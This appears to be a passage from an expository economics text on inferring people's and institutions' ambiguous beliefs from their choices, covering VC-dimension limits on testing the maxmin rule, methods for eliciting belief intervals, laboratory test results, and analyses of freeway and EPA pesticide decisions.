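Li (2016), in *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions*, gives a single answer instead of a bound. *Inverse optimization* means finding an objective that makes given decisions optimal. Here the objective is a risk function, which assigns a number to every uncertain loss. The analyst supplies a reference function as an initial guess, and the program finds the closest function that makes all the observed decisions optimal and agrees with any recorded comparisons between pairs of losses. Li measures closeness by the largest difference between the two functions.

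The risk functions must be convex, so that diversification never adds risk, and they must never assign a lower risk to a larger loss. If adding a sure loss also raises the risk by the same amount, the functions correspond to variational preferences, under which the size of a purchase can matter. These preferences are a wider class than the maxmin rule, so the function the program selects may not come from any prior set. Li also considers requiring two losses with the same probability distribution to count as equally risky, but that makes sense only when everybody agrees on the probabilities.

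Two analysts who correctly use the same data can get very different answers if they start from different reference functions. Suppose we apply the same idea to the grower who took the rent, whose interval must start at one third or lower and end at 0.6 or higher. We consider only prior sets and measure closeness on bets with payoffs between 0 and 1, so the distance between two intervals is the gap between their lower endpoints or the gap between their upper endpoints, whichever is larger. An analyst who starts from the single prior 0.5 gets an interval from one third to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.67. An analyst who starts from complete ignorance gets the interval from 0 to 1, because it already fits the data.

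Li says that the selected function can converge to the true one as comparisons accumulate, if the true one is a convex risk function. Until then, reporting only the selected function leaves out how many others also fit the comparisons. Selecting one function is more defensible when the analyst has to act on the person's behalf and needs a single function to do so. This is closer to Li's intended use, and the paper applies the method to portfolio selection.

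### Questionnaires that cannot refute the rule

None of this establishes how many choices an observer needs. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, ask how many choices are enough to ensure that an experiment could refute the theory it tests. They imagine a theorist who wants to confirm a theory and designs a questionnaire of k questions, each a choice between two acts, which a subject answers honestly. A sceptical editor worries that the theory would have fitted any answers.

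Basu and Echenique say that a theory *shatters* a questionnaire if it fits every possible pattern of answers. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest questionnaire that the theory shatters. Any longer questionnaire has at least one pattern of answers that would refute the theory, however cunningly the theorist designed it. Basu and Echenique assume that utility is linear in money, and that someone who turns an act down strictly prefers the alternative. (An unknown utility function would make all the theories more flexible.)

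For expected utility, the VC dimension is at most the number of states, so with ten states a questionnaire of 11 choices suffices. To see why, replace each question by the difference between its two acts, which is a bet that the subject either accepts or refuses. Eleven bets over ten states are always linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them pays zero in every state. Suppose the subject accepts all the bets with positive weights and refuses all those with negative weights. Under any single prior, the weighted sum would have a positive expected payoff, although it always pays zero. (If no weight is negative, refusing all the bets with positive weights leads to a similar contradiction.)

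With two states, three choices can be enough to contradict the maxmin rule. Each possible interval is a point in the triangle from the regulator's example, with the lower and upper probabilities as its coordinates. Each question corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, and the answer shows which side of the line the point is on. Three lines divide a triangle into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to answer three questions, so at least one pattern of answers fits no interval.

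With three or more states, the maxmin rule has infinite VC dimension. This means that for any number of questions, there is a questionnaire of that length for which the rule can fit every possible set of answers. In the following small example, the subject can accept or refuse each bet.

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | A prior under which only this bet has a negative expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
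| Small | 2 | 3 | −1 | (0.02, 0.22, 0.76) |
| Medium | 3 | 8 | −2 | (0.23, 0.08, 0.69) |
| Large | 4 | 15 | −3 | (0.40, 0.01, 0.59) |

All three bets have positive expected payoffs if the states are equally likely. To explain any pattern of answers, we can use the convex hull of that prior and the priors in the last column for the bets that the subject refused. For instance, if the subject refused only the medium bet, this set contains a prior under which the medium bet loses on average, but none under which either of the other bets does.

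An equal mixture of the small and large bets pays (3, 9, −2), which is at least as much as the medium bet pays in every state. A subject with a single prior who refuses both the small and large bets must therefore refuse the medium bet too. A maxmin subject may accept it, because hedging can make a mixture acceptable even if neither of its parts is.

Basu and Echenique's proof extends the example to any number of bets. If each bet is scaled so that its payoffs sum to one, it can be plotted as a point on a plane. The bets that can never lose money form a triangle, and every maxmin subject accepts all of them. The bets that a maxmin subject accepts form a convex region that includes this triangle. Basu and Echenique show that each such region corresponds to a prior set, as long as it includes its boundary and leaves some bets outside. Any number of bets can be placed just outside one side of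 the triangle, on an arc that bulges outwards. A rubber band stretched around the triangle and any selection of these points leaves out the rest, because the arc is strictly curved. So any pattern of answers to the bets on the arc could come from some maxmin subject.

The maxmin rule is still falsifiable. Three answers are enough to refute it if a subject accepts the small and large bets but refuses their mixture. Because the VC dimension is infinite, the length of a questionnaire can never be enough to reassure the editor, who also has to look at the questions.

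The Choquet model, which uses non-additive weights, lies between the two. Its VC dimension is finite but grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, the model can fit any set of answers to a certain questionnaire of 252 choices. With twenty, the same is true of a questionnaire of more than 180,000 choices.

The observer can also restrict the maxmin rule, for example by assuming that the prior set is the convex hull of at most five priors, which makes the VC dimension finite. Basu and Echenique see such restrictions as necessary for credible evidence. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to whether the VC dimension is finite, because it is infinite for some models with a single parameter. Basu and Echenique also suggest that their conclusions might change if menus could be arbitrarily large, since one choice would then settle many comparisons.

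### Learning to predict new choices

VC dimension also determines whether an analyst can learn to predict a subject's choices. Suppose each question is drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the analyst doesn't know. The analyst sees n answers, picks a preference that fits them, and uses it to predict the answers to new questions. A theory is *learnable* if a single n makes these predictions accurate with high probability for every preference in the theory and every distribution of questions. This is called *probably approximately correct* learning.

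According to a theorem Basu and Echenique take from computer science, a theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of answers needed then grows in proportion to that dimension. Expected utility is therefore learnable from fairly small samples, but the maxmin rule with three or more states is not learnable.

Suppose nearly all the questions come from a list of 1,000 bets on the arc, and the analyst has seen the answers to 500 of them. Any pattern of answers to the other 500 is still possible, so the analyst can only guess. However many answers the analyst sees, the same problem arises with a long enough list.

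### Why twenty observations can be enough

This result is compatible with the simulation in which about 20 observations nearly determined a prior set over three states, because the two differ in what an observation contains and what the guarantee has to cover.

Each question in Basu and Echenique has a yes-or-no answer. An action in the simulation consists of five numbers and usually reveals an exact worst-case cost. An experimenter could estimate that cost with yes-or-no questions by repeatedly halving the range in which it lies. If it lies between 0 and 1, seven questions are enough to find it to within 0.01, so 20 such costs would take about 140 questions. The experimenter would still not know which prior was the worst one, whereas an action in the simulation usually reveals that too.

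The simulation also used one decision-maker and one way of generating situations, which happened to test the set from many different directions. Learnability requires a single number of observations that is enough for every prior set and every distribution of questions, including one that concentrates on bets from the arc. Singh and colleagues don't claim that such a number exists. Their theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many observations and gives no rate.

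How we count errors matters too. If we continue the sequence in the table, the tenth bet pays (11, 120, −10). An equal mixture of its two neighbours pays 1 more in state 2 and the same in the other states. A subject who accepts both neighbours but refuses the tenth bet must therefore value it at no less than −1, although the bet could pay 120. An observer who knew the prior set approximately would often mispredict such choices, but the subject would lose very little by following the wrong prediction. Basu and Echenique count a wrong prediction fully even when the subject is almost indifferent.

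### What the limit looks like

Chambers and colleagues measure error in a way that forgives mistakes about near-ties, and they reach a more hopeful result. They treat two preferences as close if every pair of acts that one preference ranks in a certain order is near a pair that the other ranks the same way. When the subject makes no mistakes, three conditions are enough for convergence on the true preference as the experiment grows, apart from some technical assumptions about the space of acts:

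- The preferences are *locally strict*. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there are acts arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This excludes complete indifference.
- The class of possible preferences is closed, so a sequence of them cannot converge to something outside the class.
- The experiment is exhaustive. Its acts eventually come arbitrarily close to every act, and the subject eventually compares every pair of acts that the experiment uses.

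The need for a closed class is less obvious than the need for the other conditions. Suppose a subject prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experiment never offers 0. A preference that makes 0 one of the best options, falls steeply just above it and then rises again will fit any finite number of choices if the fall is close enough to 0. As the data grow, the fall can move closer to 0, so such preferences can keep fitting every choice while wrongly ranking 0 among the best options. Their limit is not locally strict, so a closed class of locally strict preferences can't contain them all.

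When utility is linear, the maxmin case follows from a proposition of Chambers and colleagues, though they do not work it out themselves. The proposition requires a compact set of continuous utility functions, each representing a locally strict preference. The closed, convex prior sets over finitely many states form a compact collection, and the value V(f) is continuous in both the act and the set. The preferences are locally strict because adding a small sure payoff to an act always makes it strictly better. So with enough comparisons of the right kind, the whole identified collection shrinks to the true prior set, whatever the number of states. This agrees with Gilboa and Schmeidler's uniqueness theorem.

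The result is consistent with the grower example, in which seeing more fields never revealed the grower's lower probability to the observer. The grower's decisions never included a bet that does better in a dry summer, so the record was not exhaustive.

The observer's estimate can also converge when the subject makes mistakes. Suppose the pairs of acts are random and the subject picks the better act more than half the time. The observer can then estimate the subject's preference by choosing the one that contradicts the fewest answers. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true preference even if the VC dimension is infinite, and the observer doesn't need to know how often the subject makes mistakes or why. But they bound the speed of convergence only for classes with a finite VC dimension, so for a maxmin subject with three or more states, the observer knows that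 the estimate will eventually be good but can't use that bound to tell how many choices it will take.

### Choosing the next question

Observers who can choose their questions should do better than those who wait for decisions to arise. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many of the cuts in the half-space algorithm remove nothing. In one of their three-state examples, the actions at steps 10 and 29 narrowed the outer bound, but those at steps 31 and 47 only repeated earlier cuts. They also mention an earlier driving game in which the set inferred for one participant covered almost every possible prior.

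Their remedy uses the fact that an action's costs in the different states determine the direction of the cut, while the linear program determines only how far it reaches. The observer can therefore estimate the direction of a future cut before seeing the action. In Chen and colleagues' setup, a robot can influence which situation a person faces next. For each situation it could create, the robot simulates many possible actions, computes the directions of the resulting cuts, and compares them with those of earlier cuts that succeeded. It then favours situations likely to give new directions.

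In one run, the robot gave its three options probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. It drew the most likely one, and the next action removed a region that the passive algorithm had still not explored after 47 steps. Across the experiments, the active method converged faster and varied less from run to run. It is still a rule of thumb, because a new direction doesn't guarantee a useful cut. The observer generally can't tell whether an earlier cut has already reached the edge of the true set. The robot also simulates the person's actions at random, because it doesn't yet know how the person decides.

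### Asking for the interval directly

Experimenters can offer whatever bets they like. A standard way to measure belief in an event is to find its *matching probability*. The subject chooses between a bet on the event and a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with known contents, and the experimenter varies the share of red balls until the subject is indifferent. That share is the matching probability. For someone with a single prior, it equals the probability of the event. For a maxmin subject, it equals the lower probability, and a second set of questions about the opposite event gives the upper probability.

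This works only if the subject follows the maxmin rule. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill, 2026) considers a subject with matching probabilities of 0.66 for an event and 0.26 for its opposite. Under the maxmin rule, the interval for the event's probability would run from 0.66 to 0.74. Under the α-maxmin rule, which puts some weight on the best case as well as the worst, it would run from 0.65 to 0.75 if the worst case has a weight of 0.9, and from 0.5 to 0.9 if it has a weight of 0.6. The two answers can't determine which interval is right, because they give only two equations for three unknowns, namely the two ends of the interval and the weight on the worst case.

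Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this by making the urn ambiguous too. The subject learns only the minimum share of red balls and the minimum share of blue balls. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the subject indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and between betting against the event and betting on blue. In the example with the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, this is an urn of 100 balls with at least 50 red and at least 10 blue. The subject's attitude to ambiguity affects bets on the urn and on the event equally, so it cancels out, except when the best and worst cases have equal weight.

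The search resembles repeated halving in two dimensions. At each stage the subject makes both choices for one urn. If the subject prefers the urn both times, the urn's interval lies inside the subject's own. If the subject prefers the event both times, the urn's interval contains the subject's own. Mixed answers show which direction to search next. These inferences assume that the worst case has a weight above one half. The search ends when the interval is known to within 0.15, or to within 0.05 if it seems to be a single probability. It stops after 12 stages at most, so one interval takes up to 24 choices. The subject then checks and corrects the result on a screen with two sliders, and payment depends on the confirmed answers.

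Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 233 students in three experiments. One used bags of coloured chips, from which the students had seen 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. The others used winter temperatures in Paris and Sydney and test scores at a French business school. Most intervals had a positive width, and they were narrower when the students had more information. Intervals that students stated directly were similar overall to the elicited ones, but tended to be wider when the students had a lot of information. This gives some support to asking people directly for a range in surveys.

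Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that with three or more states, intervals for single events can leave out part of the information in the prior set. For example, these intervals could not fully describe the largest set in the earlier three-state market.

### Paying forecasters for a range

A forecaster could instead report a range and receive a payment that depends on what happens. For single probabilities, economists use *scoring rules*, which set the payment so that the forecaster does best by telling the truth. One such rule subtracts the squared error from the payment. But a maxmin forecaster who must report one number under that rule behaves like the grower who stores water. If the interval for the probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.3, the best report is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the interval ran from 0 to 0.3, so the report doesn't reveal the lower end.

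The difficulty remains even if the forecaster can report an interval. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite a theorem by Seidenfeld and others that no continuous scoring rule can make the true interval the only best report.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) avoids the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with several priors may be unable to say which report is best, because different priors favour different reports. The user can resolve this by announcing how they will turn the reported priors into a decision, for example by averaging them or by preparing for the worst. But a forecaster who knows the exact method might tailor the report to it, so the user announces only the probability of applying each of various methods. Singh, Chau and Muandet prove that a suitable payment based on this random choice makes the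 true set of priors the uniquely best report, up to averages of its members.

Suppose the user will rely on either the lowest or the highest probability in the report, each with some chance. A forecaster whose probability of rain runs from 0.5 to 0.7 then has a reason to report both ends accurately. This works only if the forecaster judges the payment by the user's announced methods rather than by their own rule, and if the user announces those methods before the forecaster reports. The scheme therefore can't be applied to forecasts already on file.

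## What tests on laboratory choices have found

In experiments, few people make choices that fit the maxmin rule exactly, and nearly all who do also fit the rule with a single prior. But exact tests are so strict that hardly anyone fits expected utility either, even when the experimenter announces the odds. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how far people's choices are from each rule, and the maxmin rule does better on some of these measures than on others.

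### Exact fits are rare

Chambers and colleagues applied their two-state test to data from an experiment by John Hey and Noemi Pace. The uncertainty came from a Bingo Blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps balls of three colours moving, so people can see the balls but cannot work out the odds. Each of 129 subjects faced 76 problems and divided 50 tokens between two accounts in each one. In 41 problems, each account paid out on a different colour. In the other 35, one account paid out on one colour and the other account on either of the remaining two.

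Chambers and colleagues tested each of the six types of problem separately, so a subject could have passed all six tests with six unrelated prior sets. Even so, the pass rate on each test was only 3.1 to 7.8 per cent. The most subjects, about ten, passed the test for the type with nine problems, and the fewest, about four, passed the test for the type with fifteen. We would expect this pattern if people followed the rule but sometimes made mistakes, since a longer record gives more opportunities for mistakes. We would also expect it if they followed some other rule, so the pattern does little to show which explanation is right. Chambers and colleagues call the result preliminary and present it mainly as an illustration of their method.

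Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, designed an experiment for such tests. They recruited 127 students at a Californian university and 764 members of a panel of American adults. From the panel, they mainly analysed the 501 people who used a desktop or laptop, because the task was difficult on a small screen.

Each subject divided 100 tokens between two accounts at 20 different sets of prices. In one version, the payoff depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 blue, yellow and red chips in unknown proportions. Half the questions set blue against the other two colours, and half set red against the other two. The two halves are linked because a maxmin subject's upper and lower probabilities for blue can't exceed those for "blue or yellow". In the other version, the payoff depended on whether a simulated share price rose a lot, fell a lot or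 changed little. The students did both versions and the panel did only the second.

The table gives the percentage of subjects whose choices fitted each theory exactly. The first theory requires only that some increasing utility function over acts explains the choices, as in Afriat's theorem. The other two also require risk aversion or risk neutrality.

| Subjects and task | Any utility function | Single prior | Maxmin |
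|---|---|---|---|
| 127 students, share price | 58.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 127 students, bag of chips | 66.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 501 panel members, share price | 44.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Only one person in the study made choices that fitted the maxmin rule with several priors but not with just one. Everyone else who passed the maxmin test also passed the stricter test for a single prior, so their choices are no evidence that they had several priors.

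Some of the same people did show ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Echenique and colleagues asked them three times to choose between a bag with known contents and a bag with unknown contents. The prize was slightly larger for the known bag in one question, equal in another and slightly larger for the unknown bag in the third. About 44 per cent of the students, and 26 per cent of the panel, chose the known bag all three times. But those who did so were not consistently further from single-prior expected utility in the market tasks. Inferring from someone's urn choices that they have several priors would therefore be of little help in predicting how they divide tokens between accounts.

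### A good fit without evidence of several priors

Burghart, Epper and Fehr (2014), in *A “Risky” Perspective on Uncertainty*, report a much higher success rate for the α-maxmin model, which weighs the worst case against the best. They count 120 of their 203 participants in Zurich (59 per cent) as fitting it.

Participants could win either 60 or 20 Swiss francs. Each option specified a minimum chance of each prize and left the rest of the probability unassigned. For example, an option might give at least a 20 per cent chance of 60 francs and at least a 30 per cent chance of 20 francs, with the other 50 per cent unassigned. Each of the 25 menus had six options, ranging from a lottery with fully known odds to the most ambiguous option. The menus differed in how much known probability a participant could gain by giving up ambiguity.

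The model values an option at p + (1 − α)y, where p is the guaranteed chance of 60 francs, y is the unassigned probability, and the utilities of the two prizes are set to 1 and 0. Each person should therefore have a single rate at which they will trade unassigned probability for guaranteed chance. Someone who takes the known lottery on one menu must also take it on every menu where it adds more guaranteed chance per unit of unassigned probability given up.

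Only 33 of the 203 participants met this requirement on all 25 menus. The figure of 120 includes everyone who met it on at least 20, after Burghart and colleagues dropped the menus that fitted worst. They chose this cut-off by simulating 5,000 people who picked at random between the two ends of each menu. About 4 per cent of these simulated people reached 20. Raising the cut-off to 21 lowers the count of participants to 103.

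Burghart and colleagues estimate that in one group of 120 participants, 48 per cent were averse to ambiguity, 30 per cent were neutral and 22 per cent sought it. The other 83 participants tended to dislike ambiguity more as their chance of the good prize rose, which a constant α can't explain.

The 120 good fits are weak evidence that people hold several priors, because of how the experimenters settled the bets. They used an urn of numbered balls with an unknown mix of odd and even numbers. In their examples, an ambiguous ball pays 60 francs if its number is even and 20 if it is odd. If every option worked this way, a person with α = 0.6 would value each unassigned percentage point as much as 0.4 points of known chance, and so would a person with a single prior who expected 40 per cent of the ambiguous balls to be even.

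Options that paid the larger prize on odd numbers would distinguish the two people. The person with α = 0.6 would still value each unassigned point at 0.4, while the person with a single prior would value it at 0.6. Burghart and colleagues say that they use the model as a compact description of behaviour and do not test its assumption of several priors, so being unable to tell these two people apart is not a flaw in their conclusions. But we shouldn't count their 59 per cent as evidence that people have prior sets.

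### Strict tests and human error

Someone who follows a rule but errs now and then will usually fail an exact test. If a subject errs in 5 per cent of choices, independently each time, the chance of an error-free record is 46 per cent after 15 choices, 36 per cent after 20 and 8 per cent after 50. (Not every error produces a violation, so the chance of passing is somewhat higher.)

Experiments with known odds support this defence of the maxmin rule. Echenique and colleagues report that in three online surveys with more than 3,000 participants, only five people made choices consistent with expected utility. Ambiguity can't explain those failures, since the participants knew the probabilities. A pass rate of 2 per cent is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer another theory of ambiguity.

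A low pass rate also has to be compared with the rate expected by chance. The *power* of a test is its ability to detect behaviour that does not follow the theory. Researchers often check it by simulating random choices, as Burghart and colleagues did. None of their 5,000 simulated people fitted the α-maxmin model on all 25 menus, but 33 real participants did, far more than chance would produce. Random choice is an undemanding benchmark, though. Someone who always takes the lottery with known odds, without looking at the rest of the menu, would also fit on all 25.

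A test can also lack power in a way that simulations of random choice don't detect. Most experiments pay subjects for one of their choices, picked at random, and a maxmin subject might use that random draw as a hedge. If the subject bets on red from Ellsberg's urn B in one question and on black in another, and a coin toss decides which bet counts, the two bets together carry no ambiguity, so the subject would seem indifferent to ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which this method of payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, but they consider the problem less serious when subjects face 50 different budgets, because it is hard to coordinate choices without knowing which budgets will come next.

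### How far choices are from each rule

To allow for error, Echenique and colleagues suppose that subjects misperceive prices. Under their measure, e, the distortion of relative prices may differ between two purchases by a factor of at most 1 + e, so a record that fits exactly has e = 0. One can also read e as an allowance for beliefs that shift between choices, since the same researchers found in earlier work that errors in prices and beliefs are equivalent for this purpose.

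The smallest e that made the data fit the single-prior rule averaged 1.51 for the students' share-price task, 1.31 for their bag of chips and 1.61 for the panel. For the maxmin rule, the averages were 1.49, 1.30 and 1.60, so allowing several priors hardly reduces e. An e of 1.5 means that distortions differ by a factor of 2.5, which is a lot to attribute to carelessness. Echenique and colleagues conclude that beliefs may vary with the act a person chooses, but not in the pessimistic way that the maxmin rule requires.

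But the subjects did not choose at random. About nine in ten students tended to buy less of the payoff in a state when its relative price rose, and subjects' distances from the single-prior rule clearly differed from those of simulated random choosers. Many choices also gave nearly equal payoffs in the two accounts, which a maxmin subject would often want.

These near-equal choices make e hard to interpret, because a tiny slip can change it greatly. Suppose a buyer wants equal payoffs at any price. When the state 1 contract costs twice as much as the state 2 contract, the buyer means to take (5, 5) but takes (5.01, 4.99). When the state 2 contract costs twice as much, the buyer takes (4.99, 5.01). Both times, the buyer takes slightly more of the expensive contract.

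A risk-averse person with a prior of one half would do this only if the more expensive contract seemed to cost no more than the other. The relative price of state 1 must therefore seem half its true value in the first purchase and double its true value in the second. These distortions differ by a factor of four, so e is 3, about twice the average in the experiment. No other prior or set of priors gives a lower e. Yet each mistake wastes less than 0.3 per cent of the budget, even for a buyer who considers every prior possible.

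It is unclear how much slips like this contributed to the averages. The experiment's sliders were fine enough for subjects to equalize their payoffs exactly, and some may have done so. But the example shows that a large e need not mean a costly mistake, and that e may understate how well the maxmin rule explains choices near equal payoffs.

### Counting wasted money

Dembo and colleagues measure error as the share of the budget a subject wastes. A score of 0.95 for a theory means that, according to the theory, each choice is at least as good as anything the subject could have bought with 95 per cent of the budget. They use data from a 2014 experiment by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv, in which 154 subjects each made 50 purchases. This is the design with three states in which subjects know that one state has probability one third.

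Ahn and his co-authors fitted specific utility functions to each subject's choices. For a majority of subjects, they could not reject single-prior expected utility. Most of the others showed significant ambiguity aversion, ambiguity seeking, or a general pessimism or optimism. Dembo and colleagues object that such estimates can make inconsistent choices look like an attitude to ambiguity, so they first check how close each subject's choices come to fitting any consistent preference.

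Twenty of the 154 subjects fitted some increasing utility function exactly, and none fitted expected utility with equal probabilities. Only one fitted the broadest class of several-prior preferences that the study considers, so at most one could have fitted the maxmin rule. The scores are more informative:

| Theory | Subjects with a score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | 28.6% |
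| α-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without expected utility | 44.8% |
| Broad class with several priors | 68.2% |

In the third row, subjects have a single prior and never pass up a better distribution of payoffs, but they need not maximize expected utility. (Economists call this *probabilistic sophistication*.)

Here, allowing for ambiguity does improve on expected utility. Part of the gain is automatic, because expected utility is a special case of the α-maxmin model and can never score higher. The α-maxmin model also covers people who seek ambiguity, so some of the 39.6 per cent may not be maxmin decision-makers. Probabilistic sophistication, which keeps a single prior but does not require expected utility, does slightly better than α-maxmin at this level, but worse at 0.8, where it scores 76.6 per cent against 83.1 per cent.

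The α-maxmin model has the higher score for 42.9 per cent of individual subjects, and probabilistic sophistication has the higher score for 44.8 per cent. If we use whichever of the two scores higher for each subject, the average score is 0.038 above that of expected utility, a modest improvement.

The best-fitting values of α cluster just above one half, the value for expected utility. At α = 0.55, the probability of each uncertain state would range from 0.30 to 0.37 across the corresponding maxmin prior set. The typical subject therefore seems to have a narrow prior set, far from complete ignorance.

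Dembo and colleagues also compare these subjects with 168 others who made the same kind of purchases but knew that each of the three states had probability one third. The two groups' scores for expected utility were very similar. Much of the departure from expected utility in this experiment therefore has nothing to do with unknown odds.

Several priors helped here but not in the data of Echenique and colleagues, perhaps because the measures and the designs differ. A measure in money gives little weight to one-cent slips that e weighs heavily. With only two accounts, a cautious buyer can do little except make the payoffs more equal, which is consistent with both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. In the experiment with three states, a buyer can avoid ambiguity while still taking a risk on the state with known odds. I'd expect that to make ambiguity aversion easier to detect, but none of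 these studies applied both measures to both data sets, so this explanation is a guess.

### Bounds when no prior set fits

If a subject fails the exact test, the identified collection is empty, so there are no bounds to report. The observer can still obtain bounds by allowing for error, but their width depends on how much error the observer allows.

The grower bought (4, 6) when a dry-summer contract cost 0.6, and (3, 9) when it cost 0.7. No risk-neutral maxmin buyer would make both purchases. If payoffs can't be negative and the grower may waste part of the budget, in the sense that Dembo and colleagues use, the upper probability of a dry summer has the following bounds.

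| Largest share of the budget wasted | Upper probability of a dry summer |
|---|---|
| 3% | no prior set fits |
| 3.5% | about 0.68 |
| 5% | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.56 to 0.86 |

The bounds are tightest when the allowance is only just large enough for some prior set to fit the choices. They are tight because nearly every prior set still fails, so they should not be read as precise knowledge of the grower's beliefs. An observer who always reported the bounds at the smallest allowance that works would seem to know a great deal about people whose choices hardly fit the rule.

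The error measure e cannot produce such a table on its own, because it limits only how much distortions differ between purchases. If the buyer always perceived the relative price of state 1 as twice its true value, e would be zero, but the observer's inferred odds for state 1 would be wrong by a factor of two. The observer must also limit the distortion in each purchase to bound the probabilities.

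One defensible way to set the allowance is to use the waste in a similar task with known odds, such as the one Dembo and colleagues use for comparison. That waste shows how much people err when there is no ambiguity. This approach assumes that the same people, or similar people, would err about as much when the odds are unknown.

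## Treating an institution's past decisions as choices

In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the menu, sets the payoffs and watches one person choose. Anyone who studies the past decisions of a ministry or a regulator has to reconstruct all of this from documents. The bounds in the earlier sections then hold only under five conditions:

- The observer knows which acts were available.
- The observer knows what each act would have led to in each state, or at least what the decision-maker expected.
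- The decision-maker's aims stay the same from one decision to the next.
- The prior set stays the same too, or changes in a way that the observer can work out.
- One decision-maker made all the choices, or several people chose as one person would.

Economists have analysed the decisions in official records as choices since the 1970s, but mostly to find out what an agency valued. They took the risks or consequences of each option as given.

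### McFadden's freeway routes

McFadden (1975), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, developed a method for inferring an agency's decision rule from its choices among a few distinct alternatives. McFadden's 1976 article of the same title applies the method to the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways chose. The claim is only that the agency behaves "as if" it followed the rule, so nobody in the agency need have the rule in mind.

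The statistical tool for such problems is the multinomial logit model. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces his own work on it to a problem about highway route selection that Phoebe Cottingham was studying in the 1960s. In this model each alternative i has a score vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of its measured features, and the agency picks it with probability

exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ),

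where the sum runs over everything on the menu. The analyst looks for the weights that make the actual choices most probable. Suppose one route costs $10 million more than another but spares 50 homes, and the agency is equally likely to pick either. The two scores must then be equal, so the agency behaves as if sparing a home were worth $200,000.

The freeway study tests which form of benefit-cost calculation the agency used, how much weight it put on indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes. An observer needs the same information to recover beliefs, because the inequalities in the earlier sections assume known utilities. If a route avoided a powerful legislator's district for political reasons, an observer who knew only the engineering costs might wrongly conclude that the agency feared a landslide there.

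The model treats choices as probabilistic, so an occasional odd decision doesn't refute it, as it would under an exact test. However, the model requires an assumption about how the unexplained part of each decision varies.

### Pesticides at the Environmental Protection Agency

*The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992) studies decisions for which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published its own risk estimates. American law requires the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits separately for each crop. The study covers 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals and went through special review between 1975 and 1989. Together they had 245 uses on food crops, and the EPA cancelled 96 of them.

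In the statistical model, the agency cancels a use when

α₁R + α₂B + u ≥ 0.

R is the cancer risk, B is what growers would lose in the first year without the pesticide, and u is everything the researchers could not measure. They assume that u has a normal distribution, which makes this a *probit* model. If R counts the cancer cases that a ban would prevent in a year, the ratio −α₁/α₂ is the amount the agency was implicitly willing to spend to prevent one case.

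Cropper and colleagues estimated the model on 242 of the decisions and found that higher risks to the people who apply pesticides made cancellation more likely, while larger losses to growers made it less likely. They also tested a "bright-line" rule, under which the agency always bans a pesticide above one level of risk, never bans it below another, and weighs costs only in between. They found no reason in the data to prefer this rule to simple weighing.

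The implied price was about $35 million for each cancer case avoided among applicators, but only $60,000 for each case avoided among people who eat the food. Both figures are fragile. The applicator figure has a standard error of about $20 million and assumes that 10,000 people apply each pesticide to each crop, although the actual number, according to the study, ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand. With 1,000 applicators, the same coefficients would imply a price of $355 million. The dietary figure comes from the only version of the model in which dietary risk had a statistically significant effect.

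*An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later thesis, covers a much larger record of 2,722 pesticide uses that had to be re-registered. It too relates the decisions to measured health risks and to spending on the pesticides.

### When the probabilities are the unknown

These studies recover weights on outcomes by treating the risks as known. Recovering beliefs means going the other way, and the pesticide record shows why that is hard. Suppose N people are exposed to a pesticide, each has a yearly probability r of getting cancer from it, and the agency values the prevention of one case at w. Leaving u aside, the agency cancels when

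N · r · w ≥ B.

A maxmin agency uses the highest r in its prior set, because keeping the pesticide has its worst expected result at that value. Either way, the decision depends only on the product of r and w. An agency that puts the upper probability at five times the official estimate and values a case at $7 million makes the same decisions as one that accepts the official estimate and values a case at $35 million.

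The gap between applicators and consumers therefore has at least two explanations. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials may care more about a small, identifiable group whose members each face a high risk. The median lifetime risk was 1 in 100,000 for applicators and 2.3 in 100 million for consumers. They also suggest that officials may have discounted the dietary estimates, which usually assumed that farmers treated every acre of the crop and that food carried the highest residue the law allowed. If officials valued all cancer cases equally, they would have had to discount the dietary estimates almost 600 times more heavily than the applicator estimates to produce the whole gap. The example of the hospital and its antidotes raised the same problem, since a danger can matter more because it is more likely or because it is worse.

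An observer could take a value for w from elsewhere, perhaps from the agency's published guidelines. Even then, it may be unclear what to compare the recovered probability with, because the EPA's risk estimates already contained some caution. They used the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of a dose. An agency that puts the top of a range into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation cancels the same pesticides as a maxmin agency whose prior set spans that range. An observer therefore can't tell from the final decisions whether the caution comes from the scientists who prepare the estimate, the officials who use it, or both.

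For an event that has never happened, as with many feared accidents involving AI, there may be no official estimate to start from.

### Menus and consequences that the documents leave out

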